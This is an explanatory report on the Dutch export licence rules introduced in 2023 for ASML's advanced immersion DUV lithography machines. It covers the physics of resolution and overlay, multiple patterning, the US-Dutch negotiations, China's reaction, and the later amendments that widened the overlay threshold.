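# The Dutch export controls of 2023 on ASML's immersion DUV lithography machines

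## What is immersion DUV lithography, and why does it matter for AI chips?

In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring a national export licence for the most advanced immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It announced the rule in March and brought it into force on 1 September. ASML is the only Dutch company that makes these machines. The decision followed pressure from the United States, which wanted to limit China's ability to make advanced chips.

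### How the machine prints a pattern

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers. Lithography prints each pattern with light, using a machine that ASML's *Lithography principles* describes as essentially a projector. Light passes through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer at four times its final size. Lenses shrink the image and focus it on a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. The machine exposes a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 mm, shifts the wafer, and exposes the next one, until copies of the pattern cover the whole 300 mm disc. A developer then washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the material underneath.

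A short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, sets the limit on how fine the pattern can be:

resolution = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

Resolution is the smallest feature that the machine can print in one exposure. Numerical aperture describes how much light the optics can collect and focus, and a wider cone of light carries finer detail. The factor k covers nearly everything else, including the photoresist, the design of the mask and the angle of the illumination. Engineers have spent decades lowering k, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit. A mask of closely spaced lines splits the light into several beams, and the lens has to capture at least two of them to form an image. Below 0.25, the second beam misses the lens, and the wafer receives an even blur.

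At that limit, the three kinds of machine that matter here compare as follows.

| Kind of lithography | Calculation | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 0.25 × 193 nm / 0.93 | about 52 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 | about 36 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 0.25 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 | about 10 nm |

Dry and immersion machines use the same light, but immersion machines have a thin layer of purified water between the last lens and the wafer. Numerical aperture is the sine of the steepest angle at which light reaches the wafer, multiplied by the refractive index of the medium it travels through. Air has an index of 1, so a dry machine can never exceed an aperture of 1, and ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:1470, a current dry model, reaches 0.93. Water has an index of about 1.44 for this light. Multiplying 0.93 by 1.44 gives 1.34, so the water accounts for almost all of the immersion machines'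 improvement in aperture.

In the early 2000s the chip industry was moving to a shorter wavelength, 157 nm, until tests showed that the calcium fluoride lenses for that light produced double images. Hofman (2023), in *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*, ASML's own history of the episode, recounts how the ASML researcher Jan Mulkens came back from a conference in December 2001 convinced that putting water under the lens could extend the use of the existing 193 nm light. Chipmakers could keep their masks and photoresists. But bubbles in the water spoiled the image and stray droplets reacted with the photoresist, and ASML needed several years to control both with a ring around the lens that holds the water in place. Volume production began in 2006 at an aperture of 1.2. A year later *ASML Ships TWINSCAN XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007) announced a machine with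 an aperture of 1.35 and a demonstrated resolution of 36.5 nm. The theoretical limit is 35.7 nm, so there was almost nothing left to gain from the optics, and 1.35 is still the highest aperture that ASML offers in a DUV machine.

EUV machines get below this limit by using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Most materials, including lenses, absorb that light, so the machines use mirrors in a vacuum. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes the mirrors as smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. The newest EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55, which lowers the theoretical limit to about 6 nm. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and export restrictions keep them out of China, so immersion DUV is the best lithography Chinese chipmakers can import.

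### Lines finer than the machine can resolve

An immersion machine with a resolution limit of 36 nm can be used to make 7 nm chips. A process node such as "7 nm" is a trade name for a generation of chipmaking, and nothing on the chip has to measure 7 nm. In the first 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, the tightest wiring repeats every 40 nm, with lines and gaps each about 20 nm wide. That is too fine for one immersion exposure, which in production can print lines and gaps of 38 nm, but it can be made with several exposures. TSMC and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, both achieved 7 nm technology without EUV, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography*.

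The technique is called multiple patterning. Its simplest form splits one layer between two masks. Each mask carries every second line, so its lines repeat every 80 nm, a spacing the machine can print. The chipmaker exposes the first mask, thins the resulting lines to 20 nm and etches them into a hard film. It then coats the wafer again and exposes the second mask, placing the new lines in the middle of the gaps.

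If the second exposure lands exactly right, every gap is 20 nm wide. If it lands 2 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 18 and 22 nm, a tenth too narrow and a tenth too wide. An error of 4.5 nm takes away almost a quarter of every other gap. Overlay is how accurately a new pattern aligns with one already on the wafer. It also affects the connections between layers. When features meant to touch overlap less, electrical resistance rises, and the chip runs slower and uses more energy, as the ASML engineer Bart Paarhuis explained in a talk reported by Raaijmakers (2021). Jos Benschop, ASML's head of technology, told Hofman that multiple patterning made overlay, rather than resolution, the critical parameter for making chips smaller.

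Chipmakers have a second method that depends less on alignment. They print lines at the same 80 nm spacing, thin them to 20 nm, and deposit a 20 nm film over the top and sides. Etching removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each line. Chipmakers then dissolve the original line, leaving two thin walls in its place. This doubles the density of the pattern, and the thickness of the film sets the spacing. Doing this twice quarters the spacing, so a 76 nm spacing becomes 19 nm.

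The walls form long unbroken lines, but a circuit needs breaks in them, so a further exposure has to make the cuts. A slot 40 nm wide, centred on a 20 nm line, can drift by only 10 nm before it leaves part of that line intact or reaches the neighbouring one. Rounded corners and uneven line widths use up much of that margin, leaving less for overlay error. According to AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*, ASML assumes that the finished product at the 7 nm node can tolerate 3.5 nm of overlay error and that the machine itself has to stay within 2.5 nm. At 5 nm, the limits are 2.4 and 1.9 nm. Chipmakers set their own requirements, so these figures are rough guides.

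A lithography machine that handles 275 wafers an hour completes only about 92 an hour on a layer that takes three exposures. Each exposure also requires its own mask and another round of coating and developing, and the film method adds deposition and etching steps, which require additional equipment of other kinds. The extra steps also reduce yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and these losses compound. If each extra step ruined just half a per cent of the chips, a hundred extra steps would leave about 61 per cent of them working.

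CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that regards the DUV trade with China as a loophole, wrote that multiple patterning "dramatically reduces yields" and makes production slower and more expensive. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that the quadrupling method was usually the economic limit, but argued that it could go beyond 7 nm. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that by October 2026 Chinese firms were approaching 5 nm-class chips, but with larger chips, lower yields and longer manufacturing times. Experts in the article doubted that going further would be economically worthwhile.

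Chipmakers with EUV machines also use multiple patterning. They still use DUV for most layers because the older machines are cheaper to buy and run, but they can choose between the two for each layer. A chipmaker without EUV has to accept the drawbacks of multiple patterning on every fine layer.

### ASML's machines and what separates them

ASML's only established rival in immersion DUV is the Japanese company Nikon, a distant second. Ball (2025), in written testimony to the US House of Representatives, described the machines as "made almost exclusively" by ASML. A supply chain executive told Nikkei that most Chinese production lines used ASML or Nikon equipment, some of it old (*Can China build its own ASML?*). ASML had shipped more than 1,100 immersion machines by August 2023, about 80 per cent of them from its NXT series. China has also been developing its own immersion machines and had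 reportedly begun mass production by September 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*. An analyst Lee interviewed thought it would be harder to build them reliably and reach competitive yields.

Five NXT models come up repeatedly in the export dispute: the NXT:1970i, 1980i, 2000i, 2050i and 2100i, from oldest to newest. (Extra letters, as in 1980Di, mark variants.) The newer models are faster and, above all, align better. Their resolution hardly differs. ASML lists the same aperture of 1.35 and the same best production resolution of 38 nm for machines from the 1970i's generation up to the 2050i.

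ASML measures alignment in more than one way. An NXT machine has two moving tables, or chucks, and measures one wafer while it exposes another. To measure dedicated chuck overlay, engineers print a grid of 49 marks in each exposure field, print a second layer of marks on the same chuck of the same machine, and compare the positions. Matched-machine overlay is the error when the two layers come from different machines. It is always larger and better reflects conditions in a big factory, where wafers move between machines.

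The oldest entry in the table below comes from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci*. That machine is a sister model of the 1970Ci, which may have tighter figures. Two more rows come from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* and *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i*. For the 2000i and 2050i, ASML's product pages list only overlay against EUV machines, so the dedicated chuck figures are from Raaijmakers. The matched-machine figure for the 2050i is calculated from the 13 per cent improvement ASML states for its successor.

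| Model | Dedicated chuck overlay | Matched-machine overlay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2.5 nm or better | 4.5 nm or better | ASML |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm or better | 2.5 nm or better | ASML |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | not listed | Raaijmakers |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | about 1.5 nm | Raaijmakers; ASML |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm | ASML |

The 1980Di's matched-machine overlay is 2.5 nm, the same figure ASML assumed for the 7 nm node, and AnandTech names the 1980 model among the machines that meet that requirement. The 2000i meets the requirement for 5 nm. A legal line between advanced and ordinary machines based on overlay, like the one the Dutch government drew, has to separate machines that differ by a few tenths of a nanometre.

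A machine can also perform better than such figures suggest. The 1.6 nm is a maximum that ASML guarantees, and when it launched the 1980Di, ASML (2015) reported a demonstrated 1.2 nm. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, upgrade packages can also bring any NXT machine to the latest technology after delivery. Part of the progress between models has come from measurement and software. The 2050i checks 55 alignment marks on each wafer, up from 28 on the 2000i. It also corrects for bending in the thin foil that keeps dust off the mask. This bending had shifted the image by 0.5 to 1 nm, and the correction is accurate to 0.1 or 0.2 nm.

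### From lithography to AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend series. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area and generally cut the energy each calculation takes, so the node a country can reach limits how good its accelerators are. Accelerator dies (the pieces of silicon cut from the wafer) can also be nearly as large as the largest rectangle the machine can expose, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If stray defects ruined one in ten phone chips of 100 square millimetres, the same density of defects would ruin more than half of all dies of 800 square millimetres.

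How many accelerators a country can make depends on the number of machines, their speed, the exposures per wafer and the yield. ASML's latest machines can expose about 6,000 wafers a day. If a 7 nm-class design took 30 immersion exposures, one machine could in principle provide all the immersion exposures for 200 wafers a day. If each wafer held 60 large dies, that would be 12,000 dies a day, of which 6,000 would work at a 50 per cent yield and 2,400 at 20 per cent. Real factories fall well short of this, because machines stand idle between jobs and make other products too. Even so, a modest number of machines can matter a great deal, and yield matters about as much as the machines do.

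Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, estimated that China has several hundred DUV machines and judged that these could almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. They were arguing for tighter controls, and they estimated capacity rather than the number of finished accelerators. Much of such a fleet also makes ordinary chips. As Ball pointed out, the same immersion machines make chips at the 28 nm node, an older generation that US export controls on advanced chips do not cover. A seller therefore cannot tell from the machine alone which kind of chip the buyer will print.

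Lithography is also only one of the inputs. Multiple patterning relies heavily on etching and deposition equipment, and chipmakers also need inspection tools, photoresist, pure wafers and design software. After the wafer leaves the factory, advanced packaging joins the processor dies to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Those stacks consist of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. ASML sells its immersion machines for making both advanced DRAM and processors, so restrictions on lithography can affect the supply of both. The scarcest input limits how many accelerators a country can make, so a country with plenty of lithography machines but too little high-bandwidth memory ends up with processor dies that it cannot turn into working accelerators.

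## Why did the Netherlands act, and how did China respond?

The United States wanted to keep ASML's best machines out of China years before the Dutch rule, but it had little legal power to block their sale because ASML ships them from the Netherlands and they contain only limited American technology. US officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sales. They did so for EUV machines in 2019 and later for immersion DUV machines.

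### The dispute over EUV

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. US officials looked for a way to block the sale outright, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. Under the de minimis rule, the United States could require a US licence for many high-tech goods shipped to China from other countries, but only if American components made up more than 25 per cent of their value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and found it fell below the threshold.

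US officials were left to persuade the Dutch, and the two sides held at least four rounds of talks. In June 2019 Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. ASML's export licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, US officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology. Shortly after the visit the Dutch government decided not to renew the licence, and ASML did not ship the $150 million machine. Reuters's account relied mostly on unnamed sources, but the US ambassador publicly confirmed the pressure, as DutchNews.nl reported in *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* in January 2020.

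Liesje Schreinemacher, minister for foreign trade during the DUV negotiations, gave parliament a different account of the EUV controls. She said in November 2022 that they came from the Wassenaar Arrangement's export-control list, which many countries had agreed on, and not from a bilateral deal with Washington (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*, the lower house's record of question time). She was correct about the duty to apply for a licence, but the arrangement leaves each government to decide on each application. The Dutch government approved this sale in 2018, then let the approval lapse a year later, after the American campaign.

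### The October 2022 rules

Policymakers in Washington were already discussing whether to extend the ban to immersion DUV. In 2021 a US national commission on AI recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan presumptively refuse licences for EUV and immersion machines bound for China. In July 2022 Bloomberg reported that US officials were pressing for a halt to DUV sales. In *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2022), the Dutch member of parliament Laurens Dassen then asked Schreinemacher whether the US deputy commerce secretary had requested such a ban from her on 1 June. She replied that the conversation was confidential.

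On 7 October 2022 the United States, acting alone, introduced rules to stop Chinese-owned factories from making processors at 16 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, and NAND (the memory used for storage) with 128 or more layers. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how the rules worked. They listed 11 types of equipment useful only for advanced chips. Sellers needed a licence to supply these to anyone in China, and US officials would normally refuse it if the buyer was Chinese-owned. Equipment that can also make older chips needed a licence only if it was going to a factory that made chips meeting these thresholds. SMIC's 14 nm plants therefore lost access to both kinds of equipment, while its 28 nm plants could still buy the general-purpose machines. The rules also restricted American citizens and residents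 from helping advanced chip production in China.

These restrictions applied directly to the American toolmakers, which sell much of the etching, deposition and inspection equipment in Chinese factories. Lam Research expected to lose about $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023 and KLA nearly $900 million, according to Benson, in *Bargaining Chips*. ASML was in a different position. On 19 October ASML (2022) told investors that, on its first reading, the rules changed nothing for lithography equipment shipped from the Netherlands. Its chief financial officer called the direct impact "fairly limited" because ASML was a European company with limited US technology in its machines, Bloomberg reported in *ASML Sees ‘Fairly Limited’ Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022). ASML put the indirect effect at about 5 per cent of its order backlog, according to Caixin Global's *Chip Equipment Maker ASML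 Sees ‘Fairly Limited’ Impact from U.S. Curbs* (2022). (A factory that cannot buy American etching machines has less use for a new lithography machine.)

Other Dutch firms had more to lose than ASML. ASMI, which makes deposition equipment, said the rules would affect 40 per cent of its sales in China. China provided 16 per cent of its revenue, so the rules would affect about 6 per cent of its total revenue.

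The gap between American and foreign firms was also a strategic problem for the US government. CSIS argued that Dutch and Japanese companies might develop replacements for the American tools that China could no longer buy. It estimated that China would need decades to replace that equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The United States would then have sacrificed its companies' sales for almost nothing. The US government therefore wanted its allies to promise not to supply such replacements, and to ban exports of their own advanced lithography machines, which had no American equivalent. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, described going first as "a down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear costs too.

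### An agreement without an announcement

Estevez travelled to the Netherlands with Tarun Chhabra, who oversaw technology policy at the White House. On 22 November 2022, a week after an American delegation visited, the opposition politician Marieke Koekkoek told Schreinemacher in parliament that she feared "one-way traffic" if the Netherlands took a first step towards the United States. Schreinemacher rejected the description and said any restriction would be a new Dutch judgement about Dutch national security. She also said she did not want to leave the negotiations to the European Union, because if member states pooled their interests and bargained with Washington together, they might end up giving DUV technology away, and the Netherlands would be worse off.

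On 1 December 2022 the Dutch minister for foreign trade and development cooperation sent parliament a public letter with a confidential annex. The letter, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), described a framework for judging exports of semiconductor technology, which the cabinet had adopted on 18 December 2020 and had previously disclosed to parliament only in confidence. The minister wrote that the American rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their US subsidiaries and American staff, and that the government was talking to the United States about resolving uncertainties and limiting unforeseen effects on competition. She declined to say what positions other governments were taking.

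Eleven days later Het Financieele Dagblad, the Dutch business daily, reported an agreement to restrict exports of chip technology to China. Members of parliament asked whether the report was true. On 20 December ministers answered that no policy change was under consideration at that moment (Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues, 2022, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66)*).

ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, had meanwhile begun to argue publicly against further restrictions. "ASML has already sacrificed," he told the newspaper NRC in December (Euronews, 2022). He said that China accounted for 15 per cent of ASML's sales but 25 per cent or more of sales at its US counterparts, and that American chip companies could sell China chips made with EUV machines while ASML could not sell the machines themselves. According to van Gerven, in *ASML CEO Wennink calls fairness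 of US export controls into question*, Wennink added that American toolmakers had profited from the EUV ban because it made SMIC rely more on multiple patterning, which raised demand for their etching and deposition equipment.

In January Wennink also questioned whether the controls would be effective. "The laws of physics in China are the same as here," he told Bloomberg in an interview carried by Data Center Knowledge, and he argued that more pressure would make Chinese firms more likely to redouble their work on rival machines. ASML had a commercial interest in both arguments, but its business was in no immediate danger. In the same week it forecast that sales would grow by more than 25 per cent in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *ASML Forecast Beats Estimates on Strong Demand for Chip Gear*.

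Rutte met President Biden in the Oval Office on 17 January 2023. In front of reporters, Biden spoke of the need to "meet the challenges of China" and of securing supply chains, while Rutte talked almost entirely about Ukraine (White House, *Remarks by President Biden and Prime Minister Rutte of the Netherlands*, 2023). The official summary mentioned "secure supply chains and critical technologies" but not export controls. When reporters asked about the chip restrictions, however, the White House press secretary confirmed that the subject "did come up" (International Business Times, *U.S. President Biden and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte meet*, 2023).

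Ten days later Dutch and Japanese officials concluded talks in Washington led by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that both countries had agreed to extend some of the October controls to their own companies (*Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit*, 2023). The Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China "at least some" immersion machines, and Japan would set similar limits on Nikon. None of the three governments planned to announce the deal. Rutte said the same day that it was questionable whether any result of the talks would be "made very visible". A White House spokesman would not say whether there was a deal (Durbin and Madhani, *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*, 2023).

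The terms remain unpublished. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details were still open. CSIS thought the allies kept quiet to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. On 28 January, ASML (2023) said it understood that governments had taken steps towards an agreement covering advanced lithography and other tools, and that legislation would take time.

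### The letter of 8 March

The Dutch government first confirmed its plans on 8 March 2023, in another letter to parliament. In the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), Schreinemacher announced a national licence requirement for very specific technologies in which the Netherlands had a unique and leading position, including the most advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment. Waiting for the Wassenaar states was not realistic, because Russia could block the proposal. She based the decision on the three aims of the 2020 framework:

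1. to prevent Dutch goods from contributing to undesirable end uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction;
2. to prevent undesirable strategic dependence in the long term;
3. to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

On the first aim, the government argued in its explanatory memorandum to the June rule that chips made with this equipment could "make a crucial contribution to certain advanced military applications", as translated in Mayer Brown's *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules For Production Equipment For Semiconductors* (2023). The second aim is to keep the Netherlands and its allies from having to buy chips from countries they do not trust. The third can be used to argue for or against the controls. Withholding a machine makes it harder for a competitor to study and copy, but, as Wennink argued, it also gives the customer a reason to pay for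 a substitute. This aim included preserving "western standards" in the December letter but not in the March letter.

It did not name China either. When the member of parliament Derk Jan Eppink asked why, Schreinemacher answered that Dutch export control was country-neutral and that officials judged every application on its merits (*Eppink and Schreinemacher's Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*, 2023). They look at the product, what it can do, who will use it and where it is going. The law is country-neutral in that exporters need a licence for any destination outside the EU. But because officials consider the destination, the government can approve a machine for Taiwan and refuse the same machine for China, so the rule can affect one country almost exclusively. CSIS had noted that the Dutch government might never publish some of the most important changes, such as a decision to presume that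 certain applications would fail.

In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), also dated 8 March, ASML said it expected no material effect on its 2023 forecast or its longer-term scenarios. The company had not received an exact definition of "most advanced". It assumed the phrase covered the NXT:2000i and later models, and noted that customers making older kinds of chips could manage well with less advanced immersion machines.

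### American pressure or a Dutch security judgement?

Schreinemacher consistently presented the controls as a Dutch decision. The best evidence for this is that the cabinet adopted the framework almost two years before the October 2022 rules, so the three aims cannot have been invented to justify following them. The government had also considered the whole semiconductor sector and argued that technology had moved on since the existing controls. Ministers could also draw on intelligence assessments of foreign threats.

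The framework's date is weaker evidence for a purely Dutch explanation than it seems, however. By December 2020 American officials had been lobbying the Dutch government about ASML for two years and had already prevailed on EUV. The framework also only set criteria for judging exports. It did not itself require a licence for any DUV machine, and the cabinet left immersion DUV uncontrolled for more than two years after adopting it. A purely Dutch explanation would also have to include a reason why the need became urgent in early 2023. Schreinemacher's references to technological developments and the geopolitical context are too general to explain this, and in late December 2022 her government was still saying that it was not considering a change of policy.

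American pressure explains the timing much better. The announcement came less than six weeks after the talks in Washington, and it covered the kind of machine that US officials had reportedly been asking about since the previous summer. Schreinemacher partly credited the talks in the March letter, writing that conversations with international partners had also shown that additional national controls were necessary. Prime Minister Dick Schoof was more direct in January 2025, saying "The Biden administration pushed very hard," according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). He also called the two countries "aligned" on China policy.

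Both parts of Schoof's answer are probably true. The Dutch government shared the American worry about military use and had a framework that the controls fitted into, but there is little sign that it would have restricted these machines in 2023 if the United States had not asked. The Dutch did keep some control over the result. CSIS had inferred from the American rules that the deal covered immersion lithography in general, but the Dutch controls applied only to the most advanced models. Schreinemacher called this choice "surgical" and said it avoided needless disruption to supply chains. It also spared much of ASML's Chinese business. When Dassen had asked her whether economic motives might lie behind the proposed DUV ban, she had said yes, and added that she could not say more because the talks were sensitive.

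### China's response

Chinese officials treated the export controls as an American decision from the start. Before the deal, a foreign ministry spokesman had urged "the relevant countries" to "do the right thing" and protect their own long-term interests. China had also filed a complaint against the United States at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The day after the March letter, the Chinese government said it "firmly opposes" the Dutch decision and blamed "bullying and hegemony", according to AFP's *China issues sharp rebuke of Dutch chips tech export curb* (2023).

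Tan Jian, China's ambassador in The Hague, made the most explicit threat in an interview with Het Financieele Dagblad on 20 March. He said the restrictions would have consequences and that "China won't just swallow this", in Bermingham's English version in the *South China Morning Post*. He would not say what China might do, but said it would "not leave it at harsh words alone", according to DutchNews.nl's *Chinese ambassador to NL warns on export restrictions* (2023).

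Tan also attacked the Dutch reasoning, calling the security argument a "fallacy" that the United States used to hold back Chinese industry. He said the machines were not very advanced, made memory chips and had nothing to do with the military. Chipmakers do use immersion machines for memory, but they also use them for advanced processors. On dependence, Tan answered that China needed the Netherlands more than the Netherlands needed China, and that the Dutch would damage their own competitiveness by giving up a huge market.

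A parliamentary committee asked the government to respond to the interview. Schreinemacher (2023) replied on 21 April, in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, that Tan's statements were his own responsibility and that the government was discussing the country-neutral measures with other countries, including China. She stressed the importance of the relationship to both sides rather than answering his arguments one by one. Trade between the two countries had come to 73 billion euros in 2021, she wrote, and China would remain an important source of income for Dutch companies. Wennink's figure of 15 per cent implies that ASML sold China goods and services worth roughly 3 billion euros in 2022. Chinese retaliation could therefore have cost the Dutch economy far more than the export controls.

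The government published the rule on 30 June. Schreinemacher again cited national security and said that early publication would give companies time to adapt, according to the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). China's commerce ministry said the next day that it was dissatisfied. On 3 July it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making some semiconductors.

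Many commentators took this as retaliation for the Dutch rule. The timing makes that plausible, but the Chinese government does not appear to have publicly linked the two. Mayer Brown, an international law firm, called the Chinese controls only "potentially related" to the Dutch ones. Even if the licences were a reply, the Netherlands was only one of several possible targets, because Japan had also introduced controls on chipmaking equipment in May and the American rules were still in force.

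According to Stars and Stripes (2024), Tan told NRC in January 2024 that China would "of course respond" if the United States treated it in a hegemonic manner, but that its relationship with the EU "should not be affected".

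## What did the 2023 rule require, and how has it been widened?

Controls on civilian goods with military uses normally start with an international agreement. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement add an item to their common list by consensus, and the EU then copies it into Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, which applies in every member state. Russia could block this route, so Schreinemacher said in her letter of 8 March 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023) that she would submit a proposal but not wait for the result. Even with goodwill on all sides, a new listing can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (March 2025).

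Article 9 of the EU regulation offered a faster route. It lets a member state cite public security or human rights to control goods that are not in Annex I. The state must notify the European Commission and the other member states, and those states may then apply the same control. Schreinemacher doubted that many would, because few have this kind of industry. A Dutch decree already let the minister use Article 9, so she needed only a ministerial order, not an act of parliament. A ministerial order is also easy to amend, and the government has amended this one three times.

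### The order of June 2023

The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on 30 June. It prohibits exporting listed chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the minister. Deliveries within the EU, such as to Germany or Ireland, do not count as exports.

The exporter applies to Dutch customs and has to give its own name and address, those of the recipient and the end user, and the machine's final destination. Customs can also request the sales contract and a statement on end use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it on at least three grounds:

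- the exporter supplied wrong or incomplete information;
- the exporter broke the licence's conditions;
- national foreign and security policy gives reason to do so.

The last ground lets the government cancel a licence even if the company has done nothing wrong. The order contains no test for approving an application and no presumption of refusal. Officials decide each case under the three aims of the 2020 framework.

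Besides lithography, the list covered pellicles for EUV machines (the thin films that keep dust off the mask) and the equipment for making them. It also covered three kinds of deposition tools: one for the metal layers that set the voltage at which a transistor switches, one for growing crystalline silicon and silicon-germanium, and one for depositing insulation in gaps of less than 25 nm between wires. Exporters also needed a licence for specially designed parts, software and the technology required to make or use the equipment.

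The ministry expected 24 applications at first and 20 a year after that. These figures are a poor guide to the number of machines, because one licence can cover several models and customers.

### The test applied to ASML's machines

A lithography machine that uses light of 193 nm or longer needs a licence if it meets two conditions. Its resolution must be 45 nm or less, and its dedicated chuck overlay must be 1.50 nm or less. (Any machine with a shorter wavelength needed one regardless.)

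The order calculates resolution with the Rayleigh criterion and fixes k at 0.25, so an exporter cannot dispute the result by citing what a particular customer achieves in production. For 193 nm light, a resolution of 45 nm corresponds to a numerical aperture of 1.07. Dry machines are below that value, and even the first immersion machines, at 1.2, are above it. The resolution condition therefore covers all of ASML's production immersion machines and no dry ones.

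Overlay then separates the newer immersion models from the older ones. The table also shows the effect of a September 2024 amendment, which raised the overlay limit to 2.40 nm.

| Model | Calculated resolution | Dedicated chuck overlay | Licence under 2023 order | Licence since September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1470 (dry) | 52 nm | not relevant | no | no |
| NXT:1970i | 36 nm | above 1.50 nm, at most 2.40 nm | no | yes |
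| NXT:1980Di | 36 nm | 1.6 nm | no | yes |
| NXT:2000i | 36 nm | 1.4 nm | yes | yes |
| NXT:2050i | 36 nm | 1.0 nm | yes | yes |
| NXT:2100i | 36 nm | 0.9 nm | yes | yes |

The range for the 1970i follows from ASML's confirmation that the model needed a Dutch licence only after the amendment.

The 2023 order did not cover the 1980Di because the machine's guaranteed overlay was 0.1 nm above the order's threshold. The guaranteed figure applied because the order refers to a machine's maximum overlay value. ASML had demonstrated an overlay of 1.2 nm, which would have brought the machine under the rule.

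The 2023 order set a lenient threshold. It restricted the machines best suited to making chips more advanced than 7 nm, but Chinese chipmakers could still buy the 1980 model, which is accurate enough for 7 nm, without a Dutch licence.

### Washington reaches the older models

The order took effect on 1 September 2023, but ASML had a licence to keep shipping its newest machines, the NXT:2050i and 2100i, to China during 2023. On 1 January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had recently revoked part of that licence, affecting a small number of Chinese customers (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). ASML did not give the government's reason. It expected no material effect on its 2023 results.

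By then the US government had restricted the 1970i and 1980i itself. Most of ASML's machines had been outside American law because their American content was below the de minimis threshold of 25 per cent. On 17 October 2023 the United States cut that threshold to zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. A single American component was then enough to bring such a machine under American law. The American range began where the Dutch control stopped. ASML said the rule restricted "certain mid critical" immersion systems at a limited number of advanced plants.

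The zero threshold had an exception for machines that the exporting country had put on its own control list. The Dutch government used this exception on 6 September 2024, when it published the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024), which added the same overlay range to the Dutch list. From the next day, ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to ship the 1970i and 1980i, according to a company statement in *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* (Tom's Hardware). ASML called this a technical change and expected no financial impact. Tom's Hardware doubted that the Dutch would approve sales that the Americans had refused.

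The September 2024 extension was a little more than a technical change, because the American rule applied only to certain advanced plants, whereas the Dutch one covers every customer outside the EU. In August 2024, a Chinese factory making 28 nm chips could buy a 1980i without an American or Dutch licence. A month later, ASML needed a Dutch licence to sell it one. The ministry gave only security reasons for the extension and expected nine more applications at first, then five a year. Some old machines may still be exempt, such as the NXT:1965Ci, for which ASML lists an overlay of 2.5 nm, just above the new limit.

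### Upgrades, software and an EU-wide list

The next amendment mostly covered equipment used alongside the lithography machine. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), in force since 1 April 2025, extended the controls to tools that find defects of 21 nm or smaller, tools that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, and more cleaning and deposition equipment. Chipmakers that rely on multiple patterning need such equipment most.

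Two other additions concern the performance of machines that Chinese factories may already own. One is computational lithography software, which predicts how a pattern will print and adjusts the mask design to compensate. The other is any equipment designed to raise a controlled immersion machine's hourly output by at least 1 per cent, which is just under three extra wafers for a machine that processes 275 an hour. An upgrade kit can therefore need a licence even if ASML sold the machine years before the rule existed.

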